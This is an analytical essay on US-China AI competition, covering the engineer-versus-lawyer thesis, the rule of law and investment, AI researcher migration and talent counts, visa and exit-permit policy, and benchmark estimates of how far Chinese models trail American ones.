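Other countries don't fit the engineer-lawyer theory any better. Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Book Review* that law graduates have traditionally filled almost all of Japan's powerful bureaucracy, yet Japan has always had much higher capital investment than the United States. A historian quoted by MIT Technology Review says engineers were as common in Soviet politics as lawyers and businessmen were in American politics. The Soviet Union built enormous dams and steelworks but still fell behind. It also had a Leninist party, as China does, and Sine thinks communist parties'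 love of planning explains more than engineering does.

American history is the strongest evidence against the thesis. Six of the first eight presidents were lawyers, while only three of the latest eight attended law school, according to The Sling's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers* (2025). Abraham Lincoln, a lawyer, was president when work began on the transcontinental railway, and Franklin Roosevelt, another lawyer, built more than any other president. In the Lowy Institute's Interpreter, Grenville calls the contrast between engineers and lawyers a neat device that "doesn't stand up to scrutiny", citing Roosevelt's Tennessee Valley Authority and Eisenhower's highways.

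Wang's account of the 1960s is a reasonable reply to these examples, but it changes the theory, because the number of lawyers in office then matters much less than what the law allows people to challenge in court. A Congress full of engineers would still face the same lawsuits if it didn't change the statutes.

Career incentives explain much of China's building without reference to officials' degrees. Wu, Deng and colleagues found in *Incentives and Outcomes* (2013) that city spending was strongly tilted towards transport. Zuo reports in *Investment in environmental projects lowers mayors' career prospects, study finds* that, in their data for 2000 to 2009, mayors who invested in transport had better odds of promotion, while spending on the environment hurt their careers. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the party rewarded building, since able mayors might both build more and rise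 faster.

Officials' career incentives come closer to explaining China's construction than their degrees do. Sun (2022), in *The Innovation Cost of Short Political Horizons*, used city leaders' past working ties to identify those who could expect early promotion, and found that this expectation led them to spend more on infrastructure. *Political cycles of infrastructure investment*, which covers 2,399 leaders in 283 cities, found that growth in this investment rose and then fell over a leader's time in office. A mayor with a law degree would have had the same reasons to build. Wang himself told Statecraft that the party long graded officials on economic growth and posted them far from home, where building another bridge was the easiest way to get results.

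Personal background may still have some effect. Teng and Tian (2025), in *Political incentives and local connections*, found that mayors' characteristics significantly affected which public goods Chinese cities paid for between 2003 and 2013. A direct test of the effect of engineering training would compare engineers with other mayors who faced the same incentives.

Smith and Aoqi Wu both suggest another explanation, that countries build fast while they are poor. A country without highways gains from almost any highway, while a richer one has to choose more carefully and its residents have more to lose from a road near their homes. America did most of its fast building at an earlier stage of development, and on this view China will slow down and have more lawyers as it gets richer. Wang concedes that wealthy Chinese city-dwellers have already blocked some waste incinerators and that debt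 will limit construction, but he still expects the engineering state to exist in 50 years.

### Could the thesis be shown false?

Even a sympathetic review, American Affairs' *The Engineering State*, says the book lacks hard data on the effect of engineers in government. It says the contrast is useful mainly for getting American elites to think of themselves as builders again. It also says that counting degrees misses Wang's point, which is about whose way of thinking dominates a government. On that reading, Sine's figures don't count against the thesis, but the thesis becomes much harder to measure.

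Wang's theory is hard to test on other countries. Britain builds very little, and Statecraft's interviewer suggested that it had become a lawyerly society. Wang replied that it was a "PPE Society", after the Oxford degree in politics, philosophy and economics that many of its politicians take. If each country that stops building can have its own profession or degree to blame, no country can count against the theory. Wang also thinks Canada and Germany are hard to classify because only superpowers specialise in this way. That leaves only the United States and China, which differ in income, political system and land ownership as well as in their leaders' training.

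Researchers could test the narrower claim that places build less when it is easier to sue over a project. They could compare American states and cities, which, as Aoqi Wu notes, approve housing and infrastructure at very different speeds. Because the claim concerns permits and courts, a positive result would provide little evidence about AI regulation or export controls.

According to Grenville's summary, Tyler Cowen, an economist who praised the book, regards America's poor infrastructure as a minor irritation and expects its lead in AI to be decisive. Grenville objects that America is running out of electricity for the data centres that lead depends on. This objection applies whether or not lawyers caused the shortage.

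### Law as a support for innovation

In *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise*, Milhaupt and Zhang (2025), law professors at Stanford and the University of Southern California, call the contrast between engineers and lawyers a "false dichotomy" because law is a crucial feature of American capitalism. They recall that Americans in the 1980s feared Japan's problem-solvers would beat a country mired in lawsuits, and that the United States then outperformed Japan for decades. This shows that a large legal industry doesn't prevent growth, but not that it causes growth. Japan also had law graduates in its ministries.

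Their better argument is about predictability. An AI company spends heavily for years before it knows whether it will earn the money back. Suppose its investors see a 5% chance each year that the government will wipe out the company's value. Its chance of escaping this for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a payoff a decade away is worth about 40% less to them than under a government they trusted. A payoff next year loses only 5%. Insecure property therefore discourages long, uncertain projects most. Contracts and courts reduce the risk by letting investors enforce what a company or government has promised.

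Wang agrees with much of this. In his November essay, he writes that America has created so much intellectual property partly because entrepreneurs trust lawyers to protect it. Milhaupt and Zhang accept that too much procedure can hinder investment.

As part of a campaign against China's technology companies, Beijing halted the share sale of Ant, the payments company controlled by Jack Ma, in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, it ordered app stores to remove the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company that had listed its shares in New York days earlier. Wang writes that the campaign erased a trillion dollars from company valuations within months. An American company could have asked a judge to suspend such orders, but Chinese courts give citizens little scope to challenge the government, and nobody can sue the Communist Party.

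Tyszka-Drozdowski gives a more favourable reading, that Xi was steering the economy away from digital platforms and finance so that the brightest students would choose engineering over quantitative hedge funds. But DeepSeek grew out of a quantitative hedge fund, and Alibaba, the e-commerce company that Ma co-founded, makes the Qwen models. Two of China's best-known AI labs came from the industries that Beijing wanted to shrink. That supports Sisson's (2026) reading of the book as a study of how little control governments have over large, complex societies, whether engineers or lawyers run them.

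The same two labs are evidence that innovation doesn't require the rule of law, though secure legal rights appear to help. The crackdown frightened founders and investors, yet within a few years Chinese companies had models that Wang puts only six to nine months behind the American ones. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, discusses "smart authoritarianism", in which a government gives scientists and entrepreneurs considerable freedom within limits it sets. Chinese AI fits that description fairly well.

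How much they help is hard to measure. Wang notes that the United States has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars and China has none, and he blames this partly on the party's hostility to capitalists. He adds that many Chinese researchers work in America, though higher pay and better access to chips attract them too. China's property slump began in 2021, its Covid lockdowns continued through 2022, and the American chip controls started that October. All of these hurt Chinese technology companies at about the same time as the crackdown, so we can't tell from share prices how much damage the crackdown did by itself.

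America could also lose some of its legal advantage. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration took a 10% stake in Intel, obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that gave it a say in the company's decisions, and agreed to ease chip restrictions in return for part of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue. Milhaupt and Zhang point out that Congress approved none of these deals. The Export Control Reform Act, the same law that lets BIS change its rules quickly, forbids the government from charging fees for export licences. When they wrote in September 2025, nobody had challenged any of the deals in court. Wang still thinks American entrepreneurs have less to fear from their government than Chinese ones do, and the treatment of Ant and Didi supports his view. But legal protection is worth less to investors if companies are afraid to use it.

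## How much of the race do AI researchers decide?

Nvidia's statement that China has half of the world's AI researchers almost certainly comes from a study of conference papers. In 2023 the think tank MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute, looked up researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that 47% of them took their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. The New York Times, as quoted by OODA Loop, then wrote that China was generating "almost half the world's top A.I. researchers". Nvidia's spokesperson left out "top" and spoke as if all these people were still in China.

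About 47% of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, an AI conference, took their first degree in China, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The team drew a random sample of 186 accepted papers and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. It assigned each a country of origin by first degree, not birthplace or citizenship, so someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Ohio counts as American. Because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, MacroPolo treats its authors as roughly the top fifth of the field.

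*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that only 28% of the authors worked at Chinese institutions in 2022, against 42% at American ones. When Nvidia's spokesperson used the figure, the best available data showed that nearly half of a selective group had studied in China, but just over a quarter worked there.

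### China overtakes the United States

The balance has since moved towards China. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and in September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a new edition by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* They used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total. For the first time in these studies, more of them worked in China than in the United States.

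| NeurIPS | First degree in China | First degree in US | Based in China | Based in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

Ma and Yang give a slightly different baseline for 2022, with 27% in China and 46% in the United States, so the American share fell by either 8 or 12 points, depending on the baseline. The Economist did its own count for 2025 and found that 51% of authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of recent talent studies.

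China got ahead by training more researchers and keeping more of them. In 2025, 69% of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Authors with Chinese first degrees made up 57% of all authors in 2025, so those who also worked in China were 39% of the total. Since 41% of all authors worked in China, nearly all of them had studied there. About half of the rise since 2022 in the share working in China came from the larger number of Chinese graduates, and half came from more of them staying.

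Shares of researchers understate how much the United States still gains from migration. Ma and Yang calculate a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Because the conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, American institutions probably have more of these researchers than before, despite their smaller share.

China's apparent lead depends on how many people the count includes. 凤凰网 also cites the data company Digital Science's count of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. Among NeurIPS authors the ratio is only 1.2 to one. In 2022 MacroPolo also looked at the authors the conference chose to give talks, roughly the top 2%, and found that the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for them.

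Conference papers are also a poor guide to who builds frontier models. American AI companies have cut back on publishing their best research, as Kyle Chan told Congress in testimony published by Brookings. Ma and Yang rank Peking University first among institutions in 2025, a place Google held in 2022. Google may have fallen partly because it publishes less, so the new figures could understate how much talent is in the United States.

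The few figures on individual labs vary a lot. 凤凰网 reports that, by The Economist's analysis, 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list showed that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. Across all American institutions in the 2022 sample, 38% of authors had Chinese first degrees and 37% had American ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

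### Do Chinese researchers leave America?

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. This matches an earlier finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

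The result is more surprising than it looks, because those six years included visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which failed. But it covers only researchers who were already established in America, so it doesn't show how many younger ones never came.

The ten who left also had more influence than their number suggests. Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

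A well-known study of DeepSeek seems to suggest the opposite. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers and found records for 201 of the 223. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had at some point had an American one, usually for a single year. The Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors in June 2026. The share with only Chinese affiliations barely changed, at 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (54%).

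Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce frontier researchers without American help, and that America trains researchers who then leave. Their data support the first conclusion much better than the second. Nearly everyone who writes papers for DeepSeek works in China, so a study of these researchers will find that most of those with American experience returned to China, and will miss everyone who stayed in America and joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and tracked them over time, which is the right way to measure how many leave.

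The DeepSeek data have other problems. About a quarter of the people listed on its V3 paper labelled data or worked in business and compliance, so "researchers" is a loose description. Zegart and Johnston took careers from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of academic papers, which can confuse people with the same name. Their list of American affiliations includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company. Their data also show Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, which doesn't fit his career at a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

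Such mistakes mostly credit people with foreign jobs they never held, so the true home-grown share is probably above the reported 54%. They also make the citation counts unreliable. The update reports an average of 4,108 citations for authors with American ties, but some of those may be citations to other people's papers.

Even so, DeepSeek is hard to explain as a product of American universities. The 31 people who appear on every paper do look more international than the rest, since only ten of them had purely Chinese careers in the 2026 data. Experience abroad may matter most for the people at the centre of the work, or longer careers may just leave more room for errors in the catalogue.

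### What researchers can do without chips

Two months after the new Carnegie figures came out, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that the American labs were still months ahead. If the number of researchers decided who leads, China should have the best models by now. The shift in talent could have its effect later, because researchers' work takes time to show up in products. The other obvious explanation is that Chinese researchers have too few chips.

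Suppose testing a new training method takes 100 chips for a week. A lab with 7,000 chips for experiments can test 70 methods a week, and a lab with 1,000 can test ten. If the smaller lab hires twice as many researchers, it will have more ideas to choose from but can still test only ten a week. It could run each test on fewer chips, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. Talented researchers help this lab mainly by choosing better ideas to test.

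Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much compute as China. Combined with the Carnegie figures, this means that the United States has about eight times as much compute per elite researcher. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and many conference authors work at universities with few chips.

Better methods can make up for missing chips. If a researcher halves the computing each test needs, the smaller lab can run 20 tests a week, as if it had bought another 1,000 chips. DeepSeek reported that its second model performed much better than its 67-billion-parameter predecessor and cost 42.5% less to train. The figure is the company's own, but it is at least a measurement of what good researchers can add. Chan argues that Chinese labs work harder on efficiency largely because they have no choice.

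A more efficient method helps a smaller lab catch up only if the larger lab doesn't adopt it too. Chinese labs publish detailed technical reports, so American labs can copy their methods. If a method halves the computing power a test needs, the Chinese lab can run 20 tests instead of 10, but the American lab can run 140 instead of 70, which is still seven times as many. American labs share less in return. Chinese researchers may therefore be improving AI everywhere, including at the companies they are trying to catch.

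Most of the evidence that chip scarcity limits what Chinese researchers can test is testimony, such as Liang's complaint about the chip embargo. American universities offer an indirect comparison, since Chan says that academics there lack the computing power that companies have. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many of the 100 researchers they studied had moved from universities to companies by 2025. Those researchers may have moved to get more computing power, but companies also pay far better.

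The share of Chinese researchers who worked in China rose by 12 percentage points in the three years after the chip controls began in October 2022. Wang believes that American compute draws these researchers abroad, but if chip scarcity were a strong push, more of them should have left. The controls might still have pushed some out while Chinese jobs and American visa rules kept others in. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Ma calling China's AI industry "formidable". The rise of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot gave graduates a reason to stay that hardly existed in 2019.

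Researchers would matter less if AI models took over much of their work, as Anthropic expects in its *2028* paper. A lab could then do more research by running models on its spare chips, and China's larger supply of graduates would be less of an advantage.

### Visas and exit permits

The American government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States. A proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, and Ma and Yang name it as one likely reason more Chinese researchers stay in China. In September 2025, President Trump set a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. A lab that pays its top researchers millions can afford this fee much more easily than a university or a new company.

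International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell 9% between 2024 and 2025, mainly because 24% fewer master's students came from India, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Chinese students did not account for most of the fall.

American labs depend heavily on immigrants. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that "up to 70 percent" of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, though they don't say which lab that figure describes. They use it to criticise an order of 12 June 2026, when BIS told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government later reversed the ban.

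Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the order locked most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. This is probably an overstatement, since many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But under the order, an engineer's citizenship could determine whether they were allowed to work on a model. The 2022 chip rules had avoided this problem by leaving out deemed exports to foreign employees.

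China is trying to attract foreign experts and keep its own. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers lucrative research grants. The results so far are modest. In 2025, there were 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained researcher in China, partly because Chinese-trained authors outnumber American-trained ones by more than four to one. Ma and Yang put the ratio at 46 to one in 2022, but that year's sample was small and would have included only about three American-trained researchers in China.

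Beijing has been stricter with Chinese researchers. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. It isn't a blanket ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it covers. New State Council rules, in force since 15 September, also let officials stop people from leaving China if their breaches of export-control or technology-transfer rules may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

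Chinese officials had grown more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another account of the Bloomberg report, adds that the travel restrictions may force ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. The restrictions could also discourage people like Yang Zhilin from returning, since a successful founder might need permission to leave again.

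The argument that engineers decide who leads and the argument that American law does overlap most on immigration. Permits and courts affect researchers only indirectly, but a visa officer can decide which country a researcher works in. Even without chip controls, when a Chinese graduate moves to an American lab, China loses a researcher and the United States gains one, who can then run far more experiments.

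One argument against admitting more people is security, since some will take what they learn back to China and a few may steal secrets. The Hoover Institution found that the length of DeepSeek authors' stays in America didn't predict whether they went home, though the problems with its data apply here too. One returning founder like Yang could matter more than dozens of ordinary researchers who stay. Still, 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 stayed. If a rule had kept out all 100, American institutions would have lost those 87, and China would have been denied ten. A narrower rule could do better, but only if officials can tell in advance who will leave, and most of these people were students or junior researchers when they arrived.

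Ma has called for the repeal of the 2020 proclamation. More visas would not reverse China's lead in training researchers, because China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000. Washington also cannot recruit established Chinese engineers whom Beijing won't let leave. It has the best chance of recruiting people who have just finished their first degree and whom no Chinese company yet regards as essential, and the proclamation applies at that stage.

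## How far behind are Chinese models?

Through 2026, most of the careful tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models on public release. Dan Wang estimates six to nine months. Other measurements from the same year put the gap at a few weeks, or at 3%. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead when the chip controls began in 2022. Hardly anyone disputes that the lead has shrunk since then, but estimates of its current size depend heavily on the test.

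### The main estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models released two months earlier.

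To combine many scores into one, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model is like a student with an ability θ, and each task is like a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate how capable the models were and how difficult the benchmarks were. It then drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and found the American line about eight months ahead.

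Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a similar index that also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. For every day since 2023, it calculated how long ago an American model had first outscored that day's best Chinese model. Through December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

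In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. This gap is a rough proxy for the one between China and the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared models using a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%, with a rating of 1,503, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", though it had been smaller in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed an OpenAI model by 0.4%.

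Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

### What a gap in points means

The leaderboard's ratings work like chess ratings. If one model is d points above another, voters should prefer it with this probability:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

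Claude's lead of about 39 points means it would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons. The 2.7% gap means very little by itself, because these ratings have no natural zero. If the organisers had added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would have been 1.6%, but Claude's expected win rate would have been the same.

On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation, scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and Claude's are about 3 to 1, a 75% chance. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek multiplies the odds by about 12.5, which gives it a 93% chance.

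Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 39 points on the leaderboard, and led DeepSeek V4, a newer model, by 199 points on CAISI's tests. The leaderboard gap is probably smaller because voters mostly ask for things both models do well, such as a summary or a polite email, and then choose on taste. CAISI's tests include hacking challenges, which a model either solves or doesn't.

Percentage gaps can also shrink just because a test has become easy for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 scored 90%. The difference is only six points, but DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes.

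A lag in months is easier to interpret if we know how fast AI is improving. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a detailed analysis, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) notes that the length of programming task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a human would need, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long.

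### One model, several lags

Estimates for different models at different dates are hard to compare, but several groups tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* dates each open-weight model by the first closed model with the same score on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

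| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, in yaroslavvb's chart | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long attack on a simulated network (UK AISI) | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
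| Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because developers can prepare for some tests but not others. CAISI's nine benchmarks included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. In one, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and the other consists of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and 46% on them, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and 63%. But on six familiar benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, DeepSeek was about level with Claude overall and ahead on four. DeepSeek's claim of a two-month lag therefore fairly described the tests it reported. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks, which would make the four-month average too low.

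The measured gap also depends on which tasks an index tests. Programming and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and Chinese labs are strong in both. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about a month and a half behind on that index and, by a preliminary calculation, about five months behind on Epoch's broader index.

### Reading months off a curve

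Scores rise in jumps as labs release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The American record had been about 150 since August 2025 and rose to 153.5 in November with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The lag is five months if measured from the first American model to exceed Kimi's score, and more than eight months if measured from the last one Kimi clearly beat.

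The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. By late May it had grown to more than six months. A few days after Kimi K3 came out, when the lag was likely to look shortest, Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

Epoch AI's data can support a gap of four, six or more than eight months, depending on how it is measured. Because the scores are uncertain, the estimate depends partly on what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model was not statistically significantly better, which gave an average gap of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would have raised the average to six. Epoch also reports an average gap of eight points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.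 OpenAI needed more than eight months to get from one to the other.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. How long Chinese models will take to match today's best American model has to be forecast. For Kimi K3's generation, scaling01 estimated a lag of about five or six months by the first measure. In the same analysis, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

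### Is CAISI's estimate too high?

CAISI belongs to the same department that writes the export controls, so it has an institutional interest in the result. Its weighting also puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage. All five fields count equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one of the nine benchmarks. If the weights apply to those nine, half the total comes from the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst compared with Claude: hacking, abstract reasoning and program rewriting. If all nine counted equally, those three would make up a third of the total, and DeepSeek's lag would probably be shorter.

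CAISI's evaluation has smaller problems as well. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can't check the program-rewriting test, because CAISI hasn't published it. The statistical model also gives each AI model a single ability score, which poorly describes a model that matches Claude in mathematics but is far behind it on puzzles.

CAISI's report addresses some of this. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests after seeing the scores. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out setup mistakes. It says it chose the simplest version of item response theory because it is easy to understand and predicts results well. Keeping a test private also stops developers from training on it. These points don't settle how much weight puzzles should get, but Epoch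 independently found an average gap of seven months, so CAISI's choices probably didn't create most of the gap.

In July CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on hacking. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In one of the tests, models had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (CAISI, 2026). A security practitioner objected that Kimi K3 uses unusually many tokens and may have hit the test's limit while it was still making progress.

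UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But when it raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the Chinese models still matched the same American models as before. It had not yet tested Kimi K3 at the higher limit, so the setup could still underestimate that model.

### The estimates from autumn 2026

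The newest estimates vary as much as the earlier ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, is also quoted and thinks Chinese models are still weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools.

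Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model took 93 days to match an American model on one new index, but scored 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, about 11 or 12 points below the leading closed models. That gap is about a fifth, on an index that had made Chinese models look good in July. scaling01 had argued that summer that Chinese models appeared to be catching up in large part because American labs were holding back their strongest models, and that the apparent gains would look much smaller once those models were released.

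Measurements of the gap are most consistent for hacking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In the autumn, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, in an analysis for Epoch AI titled *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

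In December UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June, which puts it about four months behind. A steady lag can still be dangerous, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Network defenders have the length of that lag to prepare.

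I estimate the general lag at the end of 2026 at about four to eight months. I am more confident in the lower half of that range for hacking than for anything else. The lag may grow. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) could leave Chinese labs up to nine months behind.

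### Models that nobody outside has tested

Every estimate so far compares models that outsiders can use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and most customers waited until June for a related model. The best internal model is what matters for research inside a lab. If American labs wait longer than Chinese labs before releasing models, the true lag is longer than the lag between released models.

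But a secret model changes a backward-looking estimate only once a Chinese model gets close to it. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so its measured lag was the same whether or not scaling01 counted Mythos. A secret model mainly affects how far Chinese labs still have to go. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and public benchmarks can't show how good those are.

### Price and worldwide use

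A model that is six months behind may still be the better purchase. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. CAISI found a much smaller price advantage because it compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The saving therefore depends on which American model the customer would otherwise buy.

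Developers have responded to these prices. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models handle more than 60% of the traffic among the ten most-used models, according to Mozilla findings reported in UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens there in the 30 days up to early October, more than any other model, China Daily reports.

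Downloads have grown as well. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with 942 million downloads against 476 million. But some Chinese models are downloaded far more than others. CAISI found that a month after its release in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model.

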